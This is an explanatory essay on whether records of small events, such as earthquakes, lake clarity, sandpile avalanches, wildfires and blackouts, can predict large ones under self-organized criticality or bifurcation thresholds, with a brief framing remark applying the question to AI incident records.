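# What small events reveal about large ones: self-organized criticality, bifurcation thresholds and AI incidents

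## What could a record of small events tell us about large ones?

Self-organized criticality and bifurcation theory are two accounts of how a system can produce a sudden, very large event. In self-organized criticality, small and large events come from the same process, so the same kind of disturbance can end in a tremor or a disaster. A long record of small events is therefore useful evidence about large ones, which are rare. Bifurcation theory describes systems that stay in one condition until a slowly changing influence passes a critical value, and then jump to another. A record of small events in such a system may be worth very little as evidence about large ones, even though it can look like a record from a self-organized critical system.

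The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2016) counted 14,588 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in 2015, close to the usual 14,500 or so a year. A record of summer water clarity in a shallow lake might show that the bottom was visible every year. Neither record shows a trend, so a reader who knew nothing about faults or lakes would have no reason to treat them differently. Yet the earthquake counts support a fair estimate of how often very large earthquakes happen, while the lake may be a few years from turning murky for decades.

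### Counting earthquakes by size

Each earthquake has a size, which seismologists usually express as a magnitude. The frequency-size distribution of a record is the number of events it contains at each size, and the tail is the part of the distribution with the largest and rarest events. *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*, also from the US Geological Survey, lists the average number of earthquakes per year in each band of magnitude. Adding these numbers from the highest band down gives the average number per year at or above each level.

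| Magnitude at least | Earthquakes a year | Ground motion (magnitude 5 = 1) | Energy (magnitude 5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,469 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 150 | 10 | about 32 |
| 7 | 16 | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 1,000 | about 32,000 |

Earthquakes with ten times the ground motion are roughly a tenth as common. This pattern is a power law, a distribution in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−a) over some range of sizes. A low exponent a means a heavy tail, in which large events are relatively common. If a = 1, a tenth as many events exceed a size ten times larger, and if a = 2, only a hundredth as many do.

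The exponent a depends on the quantity measured. One step of magnitude multiplies ground motion by 10 but energy by about 32, so earthquakes with a = 1 for ground motion have a of about 2/3 for energy, which means about a fifth as many exceed ten times a given energy. Seismologists write the pattern as the Gutenberg-Richter relation. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2011) give it as log N = a − bM, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger and b is about 1 for earthquakes on tectonic faults. In this formula, b matches the exponent for ground motion, and a sets only the overall number of earthquakes.

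Power-law exponents can also be confusing because many papers describe a power law by its density, the relative frequency of events *at* size x, while others use the chance of exceeding x. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) explains that the two exponents differ by exactly one, so a density exponent of 2 is the same as a = 1.

### A lake that stays clear until it does not

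Lake Veluwe, a Dutch lake with a mean depth of 1.5 metres, went through the change that is missing from the imagined table. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) describes the lake as clear from its creation in 1957 until 1970, with stonewort meadows and a bottom visible throughout, even in summer. Meanwhile, sewage works and farmland streams were feeding it phosphorus. By the early 1970s the last stoneworts had gone, and cyanobacteria bloomed all year round.

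The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, point out that water plants keep a lake clear by taking up nutrients, holding the sediment down and sheltering the tiny crustaceans that graze on algae. Clear water lets light reach the plants. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the crustaceans and stir up the mud, which keeps the water murky and makes it hard for plants to return. The clear and murky conditions are both steady states, meaning that the lake stays in whichever one it is in, and returns to it after a small disturbance, as long as outside conditions hold.

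Phosphorus is the control parameter in this system, meaning that a change in its concentration can change how the lake behaves. At low concentrations only the clear state is possible, at high concentrations only the murky state is possible, and in between the lake can be in either. At the top of that middle range the clear state ceases to exist, regardless of the weather. A qualitative change like this in a system's possible steady states is called a bifurcation, and the value of the control parameter at which it happens is the threshold.

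A shift past a threshold is harder to reverse than to cause. In Lake Veluwe, the plants disappeared at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only below 0.10. Managers cut the phosphorus inflow in 1979 from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, but the whole lake was not clear again until 1996. Ecologists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

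In Lake Veluwe, transparency and plant cover had already fallen considerably by the last clear years, whereas in the simple account clarity barely changes before the threshold. Researchers also seriously dispute how many lakes fit that account at all. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, simulated lakes with and without two alternative states and compared the results with data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. The real lakes matched the simulations without alternative states. In five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, the pigment that indicates how much algae the water holds, and the relation was gradual. Capon and colleagues (2015) had earlier reviewed 135 freshwater papers and also found little evidence of such shifts, even though they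 had chosen papers with titles and keywords that referred to sudden change. They did find some reports from shallow lakes in temperate climates.

These results are strong evidence against treating the two-state lake as typical, but weaker evidence against Lake Veluwe as an example of one. Its chlorophyll fell promptly after 1979, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up sediment, which a test of chlorophyll alone could miss. It is safer to use the two-state lake to illustrate a mechanism than to make a claim about lakes in general.

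### How often, how large, how near

Small events might reveal how often large events occur, how large they can be, or how near the system is to a threshold. Asking whether small events are a warning of large ones combines these questions, which need separate answers.

Counts of small earthquakes predict the frequency of large ones fairly well. If we knew only that 1,469 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 5, and assumed a = 1, we would predict about 15 a year at magnitude 7 or above and one or two at magnitude 8 or above. The observed averages are 16 and 1. This method also needs fewer years of data: the US Geological Survey based its averages for magnitude 7 and above on observations since 1900, and those for magnitudes 5 and 6 on observations since 1990. The result is a long-run worldwide rate, which doesn't tell us when or where a large earthquake will happen. The lake's record before 1970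 doesn't give us even a rate, because the lake had never turned murky. We could count collapses across many similar lakes, but that would require records from those other lakes.

A record of small events cannot establish how large the largest events can be. Extended upward, the earthquake arithmetic implies a magnitude 10 event about every 70 years and a magnitude 12 event about every 7,000, but no number of magnitude 5 events can show whether the Earth has a fault that could produce either. The seismologist Utsu thought that in some cases it is better to treat the Gutenberg-Richter relation as holding only below an upper magnitude limit. The size beyond which a power law stops holding is called its cutoff.

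The cutoff can matter more than everything below it. USGS's *Earthquake magnitude, energy release, and shaking intensity* treats radiated energy as a measure of an earthquake's potential to damage buildings. Each step up in magnitude has a tenth as many earthquakes with about 32 times the energy each, so it contributes roughly three times as much total energy as the step below, and the many small earthquakes add little to the sum. When a is 1 or less, the average size of an event keeps growing as the cutoff moves up, so an estimate of average harm is mostly a guess about the cutoff. In the lake, the size of the jump is the distance between the clear state and the murky one, which small variations around the clear state do not measure.

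Nearness to a threshold is the hardest of the three to judge from a calm record. Scheffer and colleagues note that a system's state changes little before such a switch, even while the disturbance needed to push it over is shrinking. In their example, fishing had removed most of the algae-eating fish from Caribbean coral reefs, and nutrients were running off the land. In 1981 a hurricane badly damaged the reefs, yet sea urchins kept the algae down and the coral began to recolonize. An observer could reasonably have taken this as proof that the reefs were robust. In the following years a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the coral. The recovery had depended on one species of grazer, so it did not show how the reefs would fare without it.

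Some systems fluctuate differently as they approach a threshold. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review the methods for detecting this. They conclude that such signals, where they appear, indicate that a system is approaching instability, but not when the change will come, how large it will be or what it will consist of.

### When small events inform the tail

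Extrapolating from small events to large ones, as in the earthquake example, depends on three conditions.

Small events can predict large ones only if the same process produces both. The UBC notes put b at about 2 for volcanic earthquakes and some earthquake swarms, against 1 for tectonic ones. Using the volcanic slope to extrapolate from magnitude 4 to magnitude 7 would therefore underestimate the number of large tectonic earthquakes by a factor of a thousand. Lake Veluwe also fails this condition. One could have counted the small late-summer blooms during its clear years, but those were blooms of *Microcystis*. The cyanobacterium that took over the lake in the 1970s was *Planktothrix*, which had been absent.

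Conditions also have to be stationary, meaning that whatever governs the process stays the same throughout the periods studied and predicted. Steady yearly counts are some evidence of this for earthquakes, where the slow motion of the plates keeps loading the faults, but they are weak evidence in general. In a lake that follows the simple threshold model, clarity holds steady while phosphorus, the control parameter, rises. Phosphorus readings are therefore more informative than clarity readings, which would be flat whether or not conditions were changing.

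Finally, there must be no cutoff or second regime between the sizes in the record and the sizes one wants to predict. A second regime is a range of sizes in which a different mechanism takes over, and it can make large events rarer or more common than the small ones suggest. Marković and Gros plot Californian earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires on US federal land and the sizes of files on the internet, and none of the four follows a power law over its whole range. They also show that other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, can look like a power law over a limited range, so small events that fit a power law well can come from distributions with quite different tails.

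Data on small events can contradict these conditions, for instance when the slope changes from decade to decade, but cannot establish them. Establishing them requires some knowledge of the mechanism, or at least a few large events to check against.

### Where the two ideas come from

Physicists knew before 1987 that a system at a critical point, on the boundary between two phases of matter, has fluctuations of every size, but someone normally has to tune a system to reach that point. Allen Downey's textbook *Think Complexity* gives the example of partly frozen water, which stays that way only if someone actively controls the temperature. The need for tuning made it hard to explain why power laws are so common in nature. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) proposed that some systems move to a critical state by themselves and stay there. In their computer model,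 which they compared to a pile of sand, one small disturbance could shift a single element or set off an avalanche of any size up to the limit of the system. In such a system, a large event needs no special cause, and there is no safe distance from a threshold for an observer to measure.

The idea spread much faster than the evidence for it. In *Self-Organised Criticality*, a book-length review written more than twenty years later, Pruessner accepts that self-organized criticality exists in certain superconductors and several computer models, but judges it probably less common than its inventors thought. Many data sets that come close to a power law still lack an explanation. This weakens the theory more than it weakens the case for extrapolating from small events to large ones, since other processes can also produce both, and the conditions above do not include criticality.

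Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace bifurcation, the older idea, to Henri Poincaré's work on the shapes of rotating masses of fluid. The mathematician René Thom later developed catastrophe theory from the same ideas, and Christopher Zeeman popularized it. In this theory, a "catastrophe" is a sudden jump between states, whether or not anyone is harmed. The theory fell out of use after severe criticism of its methods, but researchers kept studying such jumps, notably in ecology. In *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) stressed that if such thresholds exist, management needs a very different approach, because a gradual change in temperature, for example, might have little effect until the threshold is reached.

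Companies, governments and researchers now record harms that AI systems cause, and they test those systems for failures that have not yet done damage. The small harms may come from the same process as the large ones people fear, as small and large earthquakes do. Or a large harm could follow from crossing a threshold that a long record of small harms would not reveal.

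## Why do self-organized critical systems make small and large events by the same process?

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld's sandpile model is a simple example of how one process can produce events of very different sizes. It has so few rules that you can run a small version on paper.

### One avalanche, grain by grain

The pile is a square grid of cells, each of which can hold up to three grains. When a fourth arrives, the cell topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that already held three then topples too. Grains that fall off the edge of the grid leave the pile. The avalanche ends when every cell holds three grains or fewer, and the program then drops another grain on a random cell. The size of the avalanche is the number of topplings.

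Here is one avalanche on a three-by-three grid, which is far smaller than any that physicists study.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile at rest | 1 3 2 | 2 3 3 | 0 2 1 | 0 |
| A grain lands in the centre | 1 3 2 | 2 4 3 | 0 2 1 | 0 |
| Centre topples | 1 4 2 | 3 0 4 | 0 3 1 | 0 |
| Top middle topples | 2 0 3 | 3 1 4 | 0 3 1 | 1 |
| Right middle topples | 2 0 4 | 3 2 0 | 0 3 2 | 1 |
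| Top right topples | 2 1 0 | 3 2 1 | 0 3 2 | 2 |

The size of this avalanche depended on how many grains the other cells already held. If the cells above and to the right of the centre had held two grains each instead of three, the same grain would have caused only one toppling. If the cells to the left and below had held three each instead of two, it would have caused seven. The toppling rule is the same in all three cases, and an avalanche grows large when it keeps reaching cells that hold three grains.

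### How the pile reaches the critical state

Avalanches on an initially empty grid are trivial at first, because most grains land in cells that have room for them. To explain what happens as the grid fills, Marković and Gros consider a closed pile, which grains can neither enter nor leave. The experimenter chooses the average number of grains per cell, which serves as a control parameter. Toppling eventually stops if this density is below a critical value and continues forever if it is above.

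The open pile moves towards that boundary by itself. While the density is low, avalanches are small and few grains reach the edge, so the slow supply of new grains raises the density. When the density is high, large avalanches carry many grains off the grid, which lowers the density. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) describes this feedback and adds that the density fluctuates less around its average as the grid gets larger.

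A large critical pile has an average of 2.125 grains per cell, well below the three that a cell can hold. An avalanche can cross the whole grid even though many cells could take another grain without toppling.

The feedback depends on grains arriving much more slowly than avalanches run. If they arrived during avalanches, separate events would merge into continuous activity. Some physicists have objected that this requirement is a kind of tuning, which makes the programmer the pile's "babysitter". The objection is partly right, but a slow enough rate is a much looser requirement than the exact temperature at which ice and water coexist.

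Losing grains inside the pile is a more serious problem for the theory. Marković and Gros explain that if some grains vanish at each toppling, avalanches have a characteristic size that no longer grows with the grid. Loading the pile between avalanches can bring it back near the critical state, but the right amount depends on the size of the grid. This restriction matters outside simulations because many real systems lose energy throughout.

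### Why the power law stops

In the long run one grain must leave the pile for every grain that arrives. A grain in the middle of a large grid needs many topplings to reach the edge, so larger grids must have larger avalanches on average. They also have a higher cutoff. The usual formula for the relative frequency of avalanches of size x is

P(x) = x^(−τ) F(x/x_c), with x_c = L^D.

Here L is the number of cells along one side of the grid, τ is the density exponent (so a = τ − 1), and D determines how fast the cutoff x_c grows with L. The function F is nearly constant for avalanches much smaller than x_c, so their sizes follow a power law, and it falls towards zero around x_c.

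For large avalanches in the original sandpile, Marković and Gros find a good fit with τ = 1.31 and D = 2.8. With an exponent a of 0.31, the tail is very heavy, since raising the size threshold tenfold only about halves the number of avalanches above it. Making the grid ten times longer on each side raises the cutoff by a factor of about 630. Yet under this formula the relative frequencies of small avalanches are the same on both grids, so nobody could identify the grid from those frequencies alone.

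Small avalanches in the same model fit better with τ = 1.15 and D = 2, and no single pair of values fits both small and large avalanches. If an observer extrapolated the small-avalanche slope over a thousandfold range of sizes where the steeper slope held, the estimate for large avalanches would be about three times too high. Watkins and colleagues concede that the founding model of self-organized criticality shows little of the clean scaling that made it famous. A later variant by the physicist S. S. Manna, in which toppling grains go to neighbours at random, scales much more cleanly.

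### Forests that grow and forests that someone plants

The Drossel-Schwabl forest-fire model replaces grains with trees. In the version that *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) describes, each cell is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. Trees grow on empty cells at a rate p, and lightning ignites trees at a much lower rate f. Fire spreads to every neighbouring tree, and burnt cells become empty. Lightning that ignites one tree therefore destroys the whole cluster of trees connected to it, whatever the cluster's size.

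In the long run, as many trees burn as grow, and this balance sets the average size of a fire. If trees occupy a share ρ of the cells, and fires burn out quickly, each step brings p(1 − ρ) new trees and fρ lightning fires per cell, so the average fire destroys (p/f) × (1 − ρ)/ρ trees. With p/f = 1,000 and trees on 40% of the cells, that is 1,500 trees. If lightning became ten times rarer and the density barely changed, the average would rise to about 15,000. Fewer fires in this forest would mean larger ones, so a fall in the number of small fires would not show that the forest had become safer.

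The density of this forest results from a balance between growth, which joins clusters of trees, and fire, which removes them; nobody sets it. In the sandpile, new grains and losses at the edge balance in a similar way. Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1996), in *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality*, add that a self-organized critical system reaches the same state from any starting condition.

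In what physicists call site percolation, the manager plants each cell at random with a fixed probability. Lightning still burns one connected cluster at a time, but the density the manager chooses now determines how fire sizes are distributed. On a large square grid, the critical density is about 0.592. Below it, large clusters are exponentially rare. At the critical density, cluster sizes follow a power law. Above it, one cluster spans the whole grid, and a single strike can burn a fixed share of the forest, however large the forest is.

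Suppose the manager plants a little more densely each year. Records from the years when the density was 0.50 would contain only small fires, and extrapolating from them would badly underestimate the fires at 0.65. Fire would spread by the same rule throughout, but the process would not be stationary, because its control parameter, the density, would be rising. Self-organization matters because it gives a reason to expect the density to stay steady, at least while growth and lightning continue as before.

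The Drossel-Schwabl forest may not reach a critical state. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger simulated grids of up to 65,536 by 65,536 cells, with p/f as high as 256,000. His results agreed with most earlier simulations where he could compare them directly, but they contradicted every earlier conjecture about the critical state. Earlier work had put the critical density of trees at about 0.408. He conjectured that it was 0.592, the percolation value, though his computers were far from able to reach that density. Pruessner and Jensen went further in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, arguing that the model has characteristic scales of its own and so isn't critical in the usual sense. The 2009 paper reaches the same conclusion and argues that the power law in earlier simulations was only apparent, over a few factors of ten in size.

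Palmieri and Jensen (2017) suggest in *The Forest Fire Model Revisited* that this failure may be an advantage. The model forest moves around near a critical point, as rainfall and brain activity also seem to do. Watkins and colleagues describe how rain increases abruptly once water vapour in the air passes a certain level. Evaporation can push the vapour above that level and showers bring it back down, so the atmosphere spends much of its time near the level without settling there. A power law may still be useful for estimating risks in such a system over a limited range of sizes, but there is less reason to trust it far beyond the sizes already recorded.

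### What an observer could forecast

Someone who watches a sandpile for long enough can estimate how often avalanches exceed a given size, up to the cutoff, but would need to know the contents of very many cells to predict which grain will start a large one.

In a 1989 paper that Watkins and colleagues quote, Per Bak and Chao Tang wrote that an earthquake is "almost dying" at several points as it spreads, and that whether it continues depends on minor details of the crust far from where it began. They saw virtually no hope of specific predictions. Ten years later Bak still thought the state of the crust before a large earthquake was essentially the same as before a small one, but he put more emphasis on how events cluster in time and space. In his models, the longer it has been since an event of a given size, the longer the expected wait for the next.

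A large release can also make another one less likely for a while, because a slowly supplied system may not have enough left to release. Watkins and colleagues therefore expect it to be possible to forecast probabilities, such as the chance of two very large events in succession. Such forecasts would be more informative than a long-run average, but much less informative than advance notice of a particular disaster.

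### A power law is weak evidence of the mechanism

Watkins and colleagues reserve the term self-organized criticality for systems with three features. Event sizes and durations scale as they do in critical phenomena, correlations between distant places and times follow a power law, and the system appears to tune itself. Most studies check only event sizes, because the correlations are much harder to measure. This can mislead, because some sandpile models in which grains move in one direction have power-law avalanches but no spatial correlations.

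The same review proposes three conditions for producing such systems: interactions with thresholds, separate avalanches, and driving that is slow compared with the avalanches. The forest-fire model seems to meet all three but lacks proper scaling, so Watkins and colleagues suspect that the list is incomplete. Experiments on real sand did not find robust scaling either, although experiments on rice piles came closer. Other researchers, particularly in plasma physics, use "self-organized criticality" more loosely, for slowly driven systems that release energy in bursts of many sizes. This difference in definition explains part of the dispute about how common self-organized criticality is.

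Power laws also have simpler origins that involve no avalanches. If a quantity y has an ordinary distribution that gives some probability to values near zero, then 1/y has a power-law tail with a = 1. When units grow in proportion to their current size, as cities and citation counts may, the sizes of the largest units follow a power law.

The coherent noise model is a stronger reason not to take a power law as proof of cascades. Each element in the model has its own breaking point, and an external stress of random strength breaks every element whose breaking point is lower. The elements never affect one another, yet event sizes follow a power law over a middle range, and large events have aftershocks. In this model, a large event does need a large cause. Small events can still help predict large ones, but only if the distribution of external stresses stays the same. A record of the stresses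 would probably be more useful than a record of the damage.

### Systems that someone designed to fail small

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, propose a mechanism in which design produces the power law. The systems they describe are efficient and robust against the shocks that their designers (or natural selection) prepared them for, but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected shocks.

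They illustrate this with another forest, which a manager plants at random above the critical density. The connected cluster that runs across the grid covers a share P of it. A random spark lands in that cluster with probability P and destroys a share P of the grid, so the expected loss is P². If the cluster covers 60% of the grid, the expected loss is 36%. Planting more trees soon makes the surviving forest smaller.

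In the optimized version, the program adds one tree at a time, tests many possible positions against simulated sparks, and keeps the position that leaves the most trees standing on average. This produces many small clusters separated by gaps where sparks are common, and a few large clusters where they are rare. The forest can then be much denser than the critical value and still lose very little to sparks that follow the simulated pattern.

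A simple example shows why such a design can have a heavy tail. Suppose that each fire in a district burns an area inversely proportional to the district's length of firebreak, R, and that sparks occur there with probability f. The expected loss is proportional to f/R, and adding a little firebreak reduces it by an amount proportional to f/R². A manager with a fixed total length of firebreak minimizes the total expected loss by making that reduction equal in every district, which makes R proportional to the square root of f. A district with a hundredth of the sparks therefore gets a tenth of the firebreak, and its fires burn ten times the area. Carlson and Doyle's general version of this model gives heavy tails for several common patterns of sparks, including bell-shaped and exponential ones, but not when sparks are equally likely everywhere.

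*Re-inventing Willis*, a critique of power-law models, objects that this derivation produces a power law only by assuming other power laws. It argues that Carlson and Doyle assume three when two would have been enough. This is a fair objection to highly optimized tolerance as an explanation of why power laws are common. It weakens the argument about design much less, because a manager who protects the places with the most sparks will leave the other places exposed whether or not the resulting distribution is an exact power law.

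Small failures are less informative in such a system than in a sandpile, because they happen mostly where shocks are frequent and protection is good, while large ones happen where shocks are rare and protection is thin. Dividing the busiest district into smaller clusters would improve the record of small fires without making the large clusters elsewhere any safer. If sparks began to fall in new places, the old record would be a poor guide to future fires, even with the trees arranged as before. Marković and Gros give the internet as an example of a "robust-yet-fragile" system, since it copes well with changes in traffic but is highly sensitive to bugs in the network software. Years of data on minor congestion would not measure the risk from those bugs.

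A designed system can still have a stable frequency-size distribution if the shocks and the defences stay the same long enough to reveal it. Extrapolation is then reasonable within the range the record covers. It is much less reasonable when engineers repair the causes of small failures as they appear, because the remaining failures are increasingly ones nobody prepared for.

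## How well have small earthquakes, fires and blackouts predicted large ones?

Counts of small earthquakes have predicted how often the very largest ones occur to within a factor of about three. But extending the slope that fits small and medium fires can predict far too many very large ones. Large blackouts are so rare that quite different predictions fit the data.

### Earthquakes

To estimate the hazard in a region, a seismologist needs the yearly number of earthquakes above some modest magnitude, the slope of the Gutenberg-Richter relation, and the relation's cutoff. The cutoff cannot be determined from small earthquakes.

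Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, measured earthquakes by seismic moment, the product of the fault area that slipped, the distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. Like energy, seismic moment grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude. In Southern California between 1981 and 2010, seismic moments followed a power law with a = 0.655 from magnitude 3.4 upwards, over a nearly millionfold range. None of the other records they examined, which included wildfires, sinkholes, storms and meteors, followed a single power law over such a wide range.

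The worldwide earthquake record has the same exponent from magnitude 5.3 to about 7.5, but above 7.6 the exponent rises to about 1.1, so the largest earthquakes are rarer than an extrapolation from moderate ones would predict. A single power law fitted to the whole record would have passed the goodness-of-fit test anyway, because so few earthquakes are larger than magnitude 7.6. The change in exponent still has a noticeable effect on forecasts. With a slope of b = 1, the 1,469 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more imply about 15 per century of magnitude 9 or more, but only five occurred in the hundred years or so up to 2011.

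Part of that error may come from mixing different kinds of faults. In *Tohoku earthquake*, Kagan and Jackson (2011) considered only subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. Using a rate and slope estimated before the giant earthquakes of 2004 and 2011, they calculated 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more per century. They regard the near-perfect match with the observed number as a coincidence, but even a rough match is impressive for a forecast that starts from earthquakes of magnitude 5.7.

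### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and caused more than $300 billion in damage. Japan's official hazard map had put the maximum magnitude for the area at about 7.7, which corresponds to less than a hundredth of the 2011 earthquake's seismic moment.

Extrapolating from smaller earthquakes would have implied that ones well above magnitude 7.7 were possible. Kagan and Jackson analysed the zone that runs from Japan to Kamchatka, where 425 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more occurred between 1977 and 2010. Their fit gives a = 0.61 for seismic moment. Extending that fit to larger earthquakes implies one of magnitude 9 or more about every 70 years somewhere along the zone's 3,000 kilometres. The zone had one in 1952, off Kamchatka, and another in 2011.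 Two events can't confirm a rate, but they fit this one much better than they fit a maximum of 7.7.

The low official figure came from assumptions about the largest possible earthquake. Kagan and Jackson and other critics blame the idea that each segment of a fault has a characteristic largest earthquake, which can be inferred from the segment's length or history. A few centuries of records may not include the largest earthquakes when those recur only every few centuries. In Kagan and Jackson's comparison of subduction zones, the largest recorded earthquake was usually well below the estimated limit, and the gap narrowed as the record got longer.

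Better statistics would have shown that the official figure was too low, but would not have given the correct one. Kagan and Jackson fitted the pre-2011 data with a distribution that bends downwards at a "corner magnitude". They found that the corner was at least 8.2, which was enough to reject the official figure. Their best estimate was 8.7, but the data put no upper limit on it.

Kagan and Jackson estimated the corner magnitude from the motion of the plates. Satellites and geology show how fast the plates converge, and earthquakes have to release most of the resulting strain. If moderate earthquakes release too little, larger ones must release the rest. They calculated a corner magnitude of 9.0 to 9.7 for every major subduction zone, and estimated that earthquakes like Tohoku's occur once every 300 to 400 years in that area. The calculation relies on quantities that nobody knows precisely,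 such as how deep the locked part of the fault goes, and doubling or halving one of them changes the corner magnitude by about 0.6. Kagan and Jackson were writing after the Tohoku earthquake, but comparable calculations published before 2011 had already given limits of 8.5 to 9.6, so the warning did not depend on hindsight.

Estimates of how often earthquakes occur quickly become more uncertain beyond magnitude 9. A straight line implies a magnitude 10 earthquake about every 70 years. Kagan and Jackson bent the line downwards in two ways, both of which fit the known earthquakes, and got intervals of about 475 and 1,750 years.

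### Fires

Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, argued that fires can be treated like earthquakes, with small and medium ones used to quantify the risk of large ones. They found that the areas of real fires followed power laws, with exponents from 0.3 to 0.5 in the United States and Australia, and that a simple forest-fire model behaved similarly. Turcotte, Malamud and colleagues (2002), in *Self-organization, the cascade model, and natural hazards*, still described the power law as a good approximation under a wide variety of conditions.

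Later records are less encouraging. Corral and González describe a 2016 study in which Hantson and colleagues used satellite images to map burned areas in eight regions around the world. Only the Canadian and Kazakh fires were compatible with a power law, and only up to a maximum size. Fires in four regions fitted a log-normal distribution better, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so the tail keeps getting steeper. The fires in Angola and Australia fitted neither.

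Corral and González then reanalysed the Canadian and Angolan records. In Canada, fires between 1 and 12,000 hectares, which made up 97% of the total, followed a power law with exponent a = 0.15. With no upper limit, that power law would put 24% of fires above 12,000 hectares, but at most 3% were that large. Extrapolating from the smaller fires would therefore have overestimated the number of very large ones at least eightfold. A log-normal distribution fitted the largest Canadian fires better, up to the maximum of 67,000 hectares.

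The Angolan fires followed a power law above about 60 hectares, with a = 0.8, although a log-normal distribution fitted more than four times as many of them. A tenfold increase in size reduces the number of fires by more than five-sixths if a is 0.8, but by less than a third if a is 0.15. Foresters can't use an exponent measured in another region, though seismologists often can.

These results are consistent with a modest version of Malamud and colleagues' claim. Researchers can use a region's own fires to estimate how often medium fires occur there, and perhaps fairly large ones, if vegetation, weather and firefighting stay much the same. The claim is weakest for the rare fires that destroy the most.

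### Blackouts

Blackout records are much shorter. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found power-law tails in several measures of blackout size over 15 years of North American data. *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) also found strong statistical support for a power law in data from 1984 to 2006. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) studied the Eastern and Western parts of the grid and estimated that large blackouts in the West pose a greater total risk than medium ones, even though they are rarer.

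There is fair agreement that the distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail, but much less on how heavy. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares four fits to the number of customers who lost power. Converted to the chance of exceeding a size, their exponents are 1.3, 0.9, 0.35 and 0.78. With an exponent of 1.3, about one blackout in 400 is more than a hundred times the smallest size in the fit. With 0.35, about one in five is. The fits cover different ranges of sizes, which explains some of the disagreement, but a planner still has to choose between them.

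The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, gives a rough check. A record for 1984 to 2002 contains 59 blackouts that affected at least 230,000 customers, and the best fit to them has an exponent of a = 1.3. At two or three people per customer, the 2003 blackout affected some 20 million customers. The fit implies a blackout of that size about once a century, though the interval could be anywhere from 30 to 400 years if the exponent is off by one standard error (the typical size of its sampling error). One such blackout happened the year after the record ended, which is weak evidence for the shorter intervals but does not contradict the fit.

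The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a different cause from earlier large blackouts, which had mostly involved overloaded lines or a shortage of generation. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the grid's voltage had risen too high. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and because some of them had been holding the voltage down, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The panel described this as the first blackout in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage.

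Europe's earlier blackouts had therefore not shown the mechanism behind this one. A count of outages by size might still have given a reasonable estimate of how often a blackout this large would occur, if new mechanisms keep appearing at a steady rate. That is a much bolder assumption than that tectonic plates move steadily. Engineers looking for this danger would have learned more from measuring voltage and how much equipment was available to control it than from any number of ordinary power cuts.

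### What the statistical tests found

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, used the same method to test whether records of all three hazards follow power laws. They chose the size above which a power law fitted best, then generated thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law. They counted how many deviated from their own best fits by more than the real data did. If 10% or fewer did, they ruled the power law out. They also checked whether other distributions fitted better.

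| Record | Events | Events above the fitted minimum | Artificial sets with a worse fit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian earthquakes, 1910–1992 | 19,302 | 11,697 | under 1% | Power law only with a cutoff |
| Fires on US federal land, 1986–1996 | 203,785 | 521 | 5% | Power law only with a cutoff |
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | 211 | 59 | 62% | Power law plausible, but so are alternatives |

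Earthquakes failed the test badly, even though they support the best forecasts, and blackouts passed it easily. This is almost the reverse of the ranking one might expect.

This is mostly an effect of sample size. The test can detect deviations too small to matter for most forecasts when it has more than 11,000 earthquakes, but it can detect very little with 59 blackouts. Clauset and colleagues show that samples of about a hundred events from a log-normal or even an exponential distribution typically pass as power laws. Their blackout data could not rule out an exponential distribution, under which very large blackouts would be extremely rare. *Self-Organized Criticality in Solar and Stellar Flares* (2019) used a different test and also found that blackouts fit a power law, but that with 210 events the test would miss small deviations.

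Some of the disagreement about earthquakes is also about method. Corral and González report that the procedure of Clauset and colleagues rejected a power law for simulated data that did follow one. With their own method, they accept a power law without a cutoff for California earthquakes. But they used a later catalogue and a different measure of size than Clauset and colleagues did, so the two results are not directly comparable.

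For fires, the fitted exponent is a bigger worry than the failed test. Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 1.2 above about 6,300 acres, much higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 that Malamud and colleagues had reported for American and Australian fires. If an analyst extended an exponent of 0.4 into a range where the true exponent is 1.2, the predicted number of fires would be about 40 times too high after a hundredfold increase in size.

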